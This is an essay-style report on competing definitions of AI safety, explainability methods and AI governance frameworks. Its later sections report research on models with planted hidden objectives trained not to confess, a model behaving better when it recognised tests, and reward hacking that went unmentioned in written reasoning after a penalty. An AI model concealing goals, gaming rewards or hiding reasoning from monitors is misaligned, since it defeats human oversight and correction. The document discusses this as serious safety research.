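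Two foundations could therefore adopt the harm-based definition in good faith and never fund the same project. A fairness toolkit would be eligible under this definition, but not necessarily competitive. A fund that adopts the definition should publish how it weighs a small chance of an enormous loss, so that applicants don't have to infer this from rejections.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical requests are more modest than the definition. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals. They want people who work on toxic outputs to follow mechanistic interpretability, and people who work on AI deception to use what others have learned about misinformation. They also think AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should be open to proposals that do not mention catastrophe.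 Someone who cares only about catastrophe could accept much of this, because a study of misinformation may well help detect a deceptive model.

### What a narrow label may cost

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, identify three possible drawbacks of tying AI safety to existential risk. It may exclude people who are committed to safe AI but approach it differently. It could mislead the public into thinking the field deals only with doomsday. And it may create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe predictions of existential catastrophe. For example, an engineer who tests surgical robots might stay away from AI safety meetings. A legislator who thinks extinction is fantasy might oppose a sensible rule on reporting accidents because its supporters call it AI safety.

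All three are plausible, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't measure them. They reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers and found much safety research on practical problems in current systems. The narrow label therefore describes that literature badly, which favours a broader one, but you can't tell from a review of papers how many engineers or legislators the label has put off. They don't want to drop existential risk, which they call a significant area of research. They hope that a wider range of people would bring fresh perspectives to it and more funding to the field.

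Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, while public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and communications organisations and were testing messages, so their findings are about how to get people's attention, and a campaign could lead with jobs but still spend its money on preventing extinction.

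A broad label may also provoke resistance. Albergotti reported a worry that if "safety" includes bias and content moderation, conservatives will see it as "woke AI" and work on the risk of biological weapons will suffer by association. Either label may put off some people whose support safety work needs, but neither Albergotti nor Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say how many.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, one that includes people and institutions. They counted human rights, social justice and democracy among the things that safe AI has to protect. At the time, the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety"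 teams that dealt with harm from current systems.

A model can pass every laboratory test and still do harm because a housing agency, under pressure to cut costs, uses it to turn families away. Incentives matter for catastrophe too. A company racing its rivals might release a dangerous model even though its own engineers had found the fault. This makes Lazar and Nelson's case about methods strong, but people with a narrow aim can accept that case without accepting a broad label, and some have. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, found considerable overlap between the outcomes that the different camps want. Kirk-Giannini co-wrote the agenda, as did David Krueger, who identifies with the existential safety community.

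### Separate names for separate problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute did much to start the field, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are projects that need different names. He reasoned that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.

One argument for a narrow label is that a shared name might encourage people to approach existential risk the way they approach fairness, by releasing a system and correcting it later. A bank can release a loan model, measure the gap in approval rates and correct it in the next version. People suffer in the meantime, which matters, but the bank can still fix the model. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond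 correctly. Planning to correct a superintelligence after release could therefore be fatal. A broad label could also mislead donors. Someone who gives to "AI safety" to prevent extinction could fairly complain if the money went to credit scoring, even if it improved the scoring.

These arguments don't settle which project should keep the name "AI safety", because each could take a new one. Some of the people most worried about extinction have already stopped defending the word "safety". A post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website (MIRI, 2023) uses "AI notkilleveryoneism", a clumsy term that would be hard to apply to loan approvals. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prefers "alignment", partly because "safety" leads people to conclude that a harmless but useless machine would count as success.

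Yudkowsky also guesses that researchers on bias are broadening the vocabulary to end work on preventing extinction. This fits poorly with Krueger's account, in which people worried about extinction were the first to broaden it, to win respectability.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long focused on existential risk, gave Albergotti the simpler advice to name the specific concern, such as deepfakes or the release of powerful models for anyone to download. The advice applies to both labels, because even the narrow sense of "AI safety" covers bioterrorism and runaway machines, which call for different experts. A funder can easily follow it by naming the harms in each programme's title, but it is harder to follow when naming a whole institute or a university course.

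Albergotti's own argument is about workload. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects people from physical harm at work, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers after layoffs, make sure every product was safe and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti argues that no organisation could do all of that well, and that the staff who guard against nuclear disaster probably shouldn't also check whether an image generator reflects ethnic diversity.

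This is hard to fault as advice on staffing. But Albergotti's comparison leaves out that OSHA can ignore discrimination at work because the United States has a separate agency for it. Where an AI safety institute is the only public body with the skills to test models, a narrow remit may mean that nobody tests them for bias. Separate teams can also work under one label, as a hospital's heart and bone departments both practise medicine.

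John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, made a related complaint about the declaration that governments signed at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), he observed that the declaration stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights and the UN's development goals, or "Pretty much all values under the sun". He also called the existential framing "unduly restrictive if not also deeply misleading", so he was not defending the narrow label, though the remark is often used that way. He objected to using a word with a specific meaning to cover everything, and wondered whether politicians had picked it because rival factions could all accept it.

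On the same page, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute makes the opposite complaint. He says the summit defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so ignored a decade of research on present harms. Tasioulas was commenting on the declaration's text, while Mittelstadt was commenting on the summit's focus. A government can use the broad sense in its statements and the narrow one in its programme, so the programme is the better guide for applicants seeking funding.

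### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli explain the stretching with "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam used in 2016 for the gradual expansion of words connected with harm. In the 1970s researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word then crept downwards to milder behaviour, such as unintended or one-off acts, and sideways to new kinds of behaviour, including the treatment of adults at work and intimidation online.

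Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened in the same way in AI. They start from its meaning in safety science and say it has expanded sideways to include injustices such as biased hiring and the erosion of democracy. The British AI Safety Institute, for instance, listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among a system's safety-relevant properties. The meaning has also expanded downwards, from trauma and severe psychological injury to milder harms such as low mood, loneliness and compulsive chatbot use. Fearnley and Habli think technology drove much of this, because older machines such as reactor controls could not flatter a lonely user or influence an election.

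Fearnley and Habli also treat existential risk as concept creep, classing loss of control over a superintelligent machine as a sideways extension alongside algorithmic bias. A funder therefore can't cite concept creep to exclude fairness and keep extinction without choosing a different starting point. Fairness is a later addition if the baseline is how Yudkowsky's circle used the term in the 2000s, but neither topic is new under Alondra Nelson's history, in which safety always included social harm. Fearnley and Habli reasonably defend their own baseline on the grounds that engineers have a settled meaning for the word and that international standards use it. But they support the claim of creep with quotations from institutes, companies and researchers, and don't count how usage changed over time.

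They take no side on whether the expansion is good. They think a broader concept encourages people to look for more kinds of risk and consider how those risks interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Once "safe" can mean several things, the developer has to specify which harms the case covers and for whom. But they also describe a field full of disputes and at risk of taking on too much. They warn that the concept could become "operationally meaningless" if everything is a safety issue, but also that the strict engineering meaning would miss many serious harms.

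A broad label makes it hard to certify a model as "safe", because an official needs a list of tests and can't write one that covers every value. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, sees an advantage in the label's vagueness and calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups work together on a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI could cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons partly because "safety" was vague enough to include all of them. Wang also describes a drawback, that a model could satisfy California's 2024 bill on catastrophic harm and fail the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or the reverse.

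### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

This argument is heated largely because some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this charge, and so have several prominent AI ethicists. If they are right, a narrow label does harm.

Swoboda and colleagues formalise the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation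 for the investment, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They grant that some trade-offs are real, since someone worried about present harms might prioritise cleaning biased training data, while someone worried about extinction might think it useless.

The reasoning in their reply is stronger than the evidence. A governor's decisions in one year don't show how foundations or research councils spend their money. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

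Häggström distinguishes two models of attention to AI. In one, the total amount of attention is fixed, so more attention to extinction risk leaves less for fairness. In the other, alarm about extinction makes people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and some of that concern spills over to fairness. Häggström cites two early studies that favour the spillover model. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose in 2023 after a surge of news about extinction, though many other events that year could explain the rise. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

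The largest test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then another 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses. Participants read five headlines with short introductions that warned of existential risks, described immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or praised AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

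Readers of existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate risks did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose slightly on the capability measure. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

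This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which a frightening headline makes an ordinary reader forget about bias. It can't settle whether concern about long-term risks diverts funding or legislation from present ones, because participants read a few headlines once and weren't allocating budgets or drafting laws. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and so might a donor's enthusiasms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open who sets institutions' agendas and where funding and regulators' attention go. Hoes was also careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

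The fixed-pool model is correct within a single fund of fixed size, because a grant to one applicant is money another can't have. A broad label can therefore create the competition that its supporters complain about. If a foundation moves its fairness programme into its AI safety programme and keeps the combined budget the same, loan audits start to compete directly with work on biological weapons. Fairness researchers gain from the broader label only if the budget grows or the funder reserves a share for them.

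### Critics who reject "safety" as a frame

Some people who study present harms don't want their work to be called AI safety. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wrote *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) just after a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the full spectrum of AI risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Many advocates welcomed the speech, but Chen thought it was both clever politics and a trap.

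The argument rests on a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence look legitimate, and that reformers ended up improving police procedure while American prisons grew. Chen expects something similar with AI, which Chen thinks is profitable because of surveillance and the weakening of workers' power. When these are treated as safety issues, Chen argues, they become matters for audits, standards and reporting requirements, and activists who object to the whole arrangement can only ask for improvements to those procedures.

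A parallel with the 1940s can't prove that this will happen, and Chen acknowledges that people who strengthen privacy protections and reduce bias are making AI safer. Campaigners can demand both audits and bans. Wang, who also wants to keep "safety for whom?" open as a political question, points out that the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, so safety law can do more than require paperwork.

Still, Chen has identified a real drawback to being counted as AI safety. Even the harm-based definition excludes most questions of power and legitimacy. A fund that follows it has little reason to pay a fairness researcher to ask whether a bank should collect its customers' data at all, and a researcher who needs the grant may stop asking.

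## Explainability: when an explanation makes a system safer

Three different things are called explanation, so "explainability" in a grant proposal could mean any of them. The first shows how much each input contributed to an output, as when a bank's software reports that income counted for more than postcode. The second identifies what change would have got a rejected applicant's loan approved. The third, mechanistic interpretability, explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

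Under the harm-based definition, aiming to prevent harm is enough for work to count as AI safety, but a funder will usually want more than a good intention. A practical test is whether the explanation lets someone find or prevent a harm they would otherwise miss. For example, a bank doesn't need a special tool to find a fault that it could find by running its model on a few test cases.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

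Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a popular method for dividing the credit. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to share out a payoff that several players earn together. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. The software measures how much the output changes when it adds an input's value. That change depends on which other inputs it has already added, so the method averages over every possible order:

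$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that excludes input *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average output given only the inputs in *S*. The bracketed term is what input *i* adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

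Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's income and postcode to give a score from 0 to 1, and the bank approves applicants with high scores. The average score is 0.30 when neither input is known. For one applicant, it rises to 0.50 when only her income is known, 0.40 when only her postcode is known, and 0.80 when both are known. The inputs can be added in either order, and each order gets half the weight.

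| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income gets 0.30 and postcode gets 0.20, which add up to the 0.50 gap between this applicant's score and the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the credits add up exactly to the gap, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

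The credits don't show how the inputs work together. In this example, knowing both raises the score by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits that extra amount equally between them. Another model might have averages of 0.30, 0.60 with income, 0.50 with postcode and 0.80 with both. Its inputs don't interact, yet income again gets 0.30 and postcode 0.20. An auditor who suspects that income counts for more in some neighbourhoods than in others would want to tell these two models apart, but couldn't do so from the credits.

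The score with "only income known" also depends on how the software fills in the missing postcode. A loan model needs some postcode to produce a score, so the software tries many and averages the results. It could draw them from all applicants, which may create combinations that rarely occur, such as a very high income in the poorest district. Or it could draw them only from applicants with a similar income, but then postcode can get credit even if the model ignores it, because a postcode is a clue to income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, points out that Lundberg and Lee's proof applies only after someone has made this choice. The choice could change an auditor's finding on whether a bank uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

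A more serious problem is that SHAP's credits may not show how the model would behave if the facts were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that share two of SHAP's properties: the credits add up to the gap from the average, and an input that acts independently gets the credit it would get on its own. The paper proves that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a person relying on such a method may do no better than random guessing at predicting the effect of changing an input. Positive credit for income doesn't mean that a higher income would raise the score, and an input with zero credit may still affect it. The credits have to account for the whole gap from the average, so they partly reflect how the model treats applicants very unlike this one.

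Medical researchers have used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that certain eligibility rules for a clinical trial had no effect on survival. The theorem is about the worst case over a large class of models, so it doesn't prove this conclusion wrong, and the methods do work for simple linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model many times. For example, a loan officer can check whether £5,000 more income would help by adding it to the income in the application and looking at the new score.

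### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations turn that kind of query into an answer for the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them as a remedy for people who receive unfavourable automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. Software finds such an explanation by looking for a small change to the inputs that would have led to the desired result, with everything else kept the same.

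The smallest change may be one the applicant can't make, such as being five years older, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several alternatives. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, none of which requires describing how the model works internally. The applicant doesn't have to make sense of millions of variables, and the bank can keep its trade secrets.

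European law has moved in this direction. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, describes a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025 the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result, and that merely handing over an algorithm would not be a good enough explanation.

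An explanation like this could reveal that the credit agency held wrong information, and so pass the test for one person. To find a fault that affects thousands, someone would have to collect many explanations and notice, for instance, that applicants in one district consistently need £8,000 more income than applicants elsewhere. The bank could find the same pattern by querying its model directly, so the explanations add most when outsiders hold them and the bank has not looked.

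Counterfactuals also describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues make clear that a counterfactual explanation requires no knowledge of real causes. If the model treats a recent change of address as a sign of unreliability, a faithful explanation will show that not moving would have helped. This can help someone with better knowledge spot a bad rule, but it can also lead an applicant to reorganise her life around it.

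### Looking inside the model

Shapley values and counterfactuals both explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons why safety researchers want to look inside the model. A deceptive model might behave well whenever someone tests it, and some definitions of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions, so two models with the same outputs could differ in whether they discriminate. Transparency is therefore one of the concerns that AI ethics and AI safety research share, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

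Mechanistic interpretability usually starts with activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers record them and look for patterns that match recognisable concepts, such as flattery or a medical topic. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People or other models then label the features by checking which texts activate them.

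A pattern that appears whenever a model lies might be a by-product of lying, with no role in producing it. To test this, researchers can record the model's activations during honest and dishonest answers, subtract the dishonest activations from the honest ones, and add the difference to the model's activations while it answers a new question. If the model becomes more honest, the pattern probably has some causal role. A heat map of influential inputs doesn't show what happens between input and output.

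### Pictures that barely depend on the model

Hospitals and regulators have seen many attribution heat maps called saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. These maps can help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis only if they depend on the model that made it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, and a simple edge detector, which doesn't use a model at all, produced similar pictures. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed because their maps did change as the network lost its training. Some of the remaining methods still showed the shape of a bird after much of the network was random, even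 though the signs of the maps' underlying values had changed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. The network memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and getting the same explanation as before. Such an explanation can't be about the relationship between the scan and the disease.

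*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the verdicts on particular methods less certain by showing that the results of the checks depend on the images and the task. When an image contained two objects and only one of them determined the right answer, Guided BackProp highlighted the correct object and passed the checks. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the checks on its own model and scans rather than rely on a published list of good and bad methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classify the 2018 paper as research on a safety risk, "lack of monitoring". This seems fair, since somebody who trusts an uninformative heat map may stop looking for errors.

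### Whether people catch more mistakes

An attribution map can depend on the model and still not help the person reading it. The best-known evidence that explanations can help comes from Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who introduced an attribution method called LIME in 2016. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves always had snow behind them. They then showed its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten trusted the model before seeing explanations, and only three did afterwards, because the explanations highlighted the snow.

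A larger experiment on medical diagnosis was much less encouraging. In a 2023 *JAMA* paper, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. It fell by about 9 points among those who saw the same predictions with heat maps, which often highlighted irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray. The difference was small enough to be chance.

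Much of the difference may be because the students were judging a model while the clinicians were assessing a patient. Someone who looks at several explanations to decide whether a model is any good has time to notice the snow. A doctor with one X-ray and a confident prediction has less reason to question the highlighted area, and may not know that the software can be biased in this way. So a heat map is probably more useful to the team that approves a radiology model than to the doctor who uses it. A proposal that assumes doctors will catch the model's errors should include a trial with doctors.

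### Searching for a hidden objective

People worried about catastrophe want to know whether a model is concealing a goal. Methods for detecting this are hard to test on real examples, because nobody knows which models have such a goal. Researchers at Anthropic therefore planted one in a model in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the exercise. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the automated judge that scores answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data.

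Samuel Marks and colleagues, who ran the exercise, reported that three of the four investigating teams found the objective. The DeepMind paper adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The exercise is good evidence that skilled people with plenty of access can uncover a concealed goal. It is weaker evidence for interpretability because of this reliance on training data. An outside auditor without that data would be in the same position as the team that failed. The exercise also involved only one model with one flaw.

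Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried something similar on a larger scale. They planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and trained the models not to confess to them. The 14 kinds of behaviour included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator, built on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

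With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another model to write many varied fragments of text, had the model under investigation continue them without the usual chat format, and gave the investigator the results. Interpretability tools raised the average slightly on the easier models, from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders supplied by Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

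Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator was part of the problem, because it sometimes failed to use the relevant evidence a tool produced, separate it from noise or turn it into a correct guess. A stronger investigator or a human expert might do better with the same tools. Still, a funder looking for the most effective way to find these particular behaviours would have chosen better prompts.

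These figures also show that a clean result may mean little. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit finds such goals half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. That is useful, but few people would release a dangerous system on that evidence alone.

Developers already use audits as part of a larger argument. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic (2025) used an alignment audit to support the claim that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals. It considered separately whether deception could have distorted the evidence. Interpretability can help check for such distortion. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns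 associated with treating a situation as a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Ordinary testing had made the model look somewhat better than it was, and its outputs alone had not revealed this.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is an explanation in the everyday sense, and it is easy to use because a person or a second model can read it and flag a plan to cheat. Operators can do this while the model is working, which makes it a form of the real-time monitoring that NIST recommends even in its narrow entry for "safe". This monitoring is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

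In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which the company had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, as when the cleaning robot switches off its vision. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

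Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the technical details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to hacking. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. If that increase is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model openly mentioned about 89 of the first 100, compared with about 80 of the 126. Anyone counting only the mentions would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

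In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which is sensible even if the effect is usually smaller. The finding appears in the loss-of-control section of Google's safety report.

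Written reasoning could also become less informative without any such mistake. OpenAI has studied "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about how people are testing or supervising it, and warns that this may not remain legible in the written reasoning during training. Models may also do more of their thinking outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, describes a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If the important steps aren't written down, a monitor that reads text can't catch them, and researchers will have more need for tools that examine the model's internal computations.

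### How much interpretability can deliver

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that mechanistic interpretability is safety work, but they disagree about how much safety it can provide. Dario Amodei, who led the 2016 paper on accidents and is now Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. His main reason was that people can't easily rule out deception by watching a model's behaviour, because a deceptive model would behave well while they watched.

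Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope about ten days later in a post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current tools give an incomplete and error-prone picture, and that it is very hard to prove a network contains no deception. He didn't think behavioural testing would be reliable enough either, and recommended interpretability as one layer of protection among several. In December 2025 his team announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models, and towards specific problems on which it could measure progress and compare its tools with simpler methods.

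AuditBench gives limited support to Nanda's side. The simpler methods performed best, and tools that helped on the easy models often made results worse on the hard ones, which are presumably more like a model skilled at concealment. But Amodei's argument about deception remains strong. All the successful prompting tools depended on the model revealing something in its output, and a more capable model might not. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that partial tools can be valuable long before they are reliable enough to certify a model as safe.

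Goodfire wants to use interpretability to train models as well as inspect them. In early 2026 it described rewarding a model according to internal signals of whether its statements were true, to reduce false claims. This could prevent harm directly, for example by making a medical chatbot less likely to invent a dose. Some safety researchers worry that a model trained this way will learn to satisfy the signal without becoming more truthful. Google's accident with written reasoning is a reason to take this worry seriously, although training may distort internal activations less easily than text. A funder could reasonably support this work on the condition that the developer keeps some detectors out of training and uses them only to check the finished model.

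## Governance frameworks: which harms they address and whether they work

If an auditor finds a hidden goal in a model, someone still has to decide whether the company can release the model. A governance framework should specify in advance who makes that decision and what evidence they need. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both worry about inadequate governance, so governance seems to be common ground between the two fields.

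But the two groups often have different frameworks in mind. Some frameworks help an organisation manage the everyday risks of its AI, such as a radiology model missing tumours. Others commit the companies that build the most capable models to precautions against extreme harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A grant proposal for "AI governance" could be about either kind.

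### Approving a radiology model

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a good example of an everyday governance framework. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that looks for tumours in chest scans.

- Govern: the hospital decides who is responsible for the model, how much risk it will accept and where staff should report problems.
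- Map: the team describes the setting, including which patients the hospital scans, whether a doctor checks every result and what happens if the model misses a tumour.
- Measure: the team tests the model on the hospital's own scans and checks whether it misses more tumours in some groups of patients than in others.
- Manage: the responsible person decides whether to go ahead, and the team plans how to monitor the model and switch it off.

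NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so a hospital buying a tumour-detection model decides whether to use it and appoints the people who carry it out. They can stop the purchase at the last step, but NIST doesn't specify how many missed tumours should lead them to do so. NIST also warns that the actions under each function aren't a checklist and needn't happen in a fixed order. This makes the framework easy to adapt to a bank or a school, but it also allows a hospital to work through all four functions and still buy a bad model.

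ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, is stricter about procedure. An organisation that adopts it must have an AI policy, assess risks, audit itself and have senior managers review the results, and an outside auditor can certify that it does these things. The certificate covers only the organisation's management system, so a certified supplier can still sell a radiology model that performs poorly on a particular hospital's scanners.

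The hospital could learn more about the model from a model card, a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. If the card showed that the developer had used scans from only one make of machine, the hospital would know to test the model on scans from its own machines. Model cards, audits and management standards can help with almost any harm, including unfair treatment and loss of privacy.

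### Releasing a frontier model

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET has suggested that it may indicate the norms frontier developers worldwide will be expected to follow.

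The chapter deals with "systemic risk", which in EU law means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

A company that has signed the code and is training a model above the threshold must write a framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. For the risk of biological weapons, for example, the framework must set out measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company might put general textbook knowledge in a low tier, and the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen in a higher one. The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would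 require.

The company runs quick tests at points it has chosen during training, and a full assessment before release. If the full assessment puts the model in the higher tier, the company must decide whether its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It must allow a margin for error, because testers may have missed some of what the model can do, or users may find a way around the filters. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must hold the model back or restrict access to it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment until it judges the risk acceptable.

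This is a much clearer stopping rule than anything in NIST's framework, but the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own product. It must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office that includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report is due only when the model goes on sale, and the AI Office may allow another 15 working days for the full version. The company does not need official approval to release the model, although the Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model under the AI Act.

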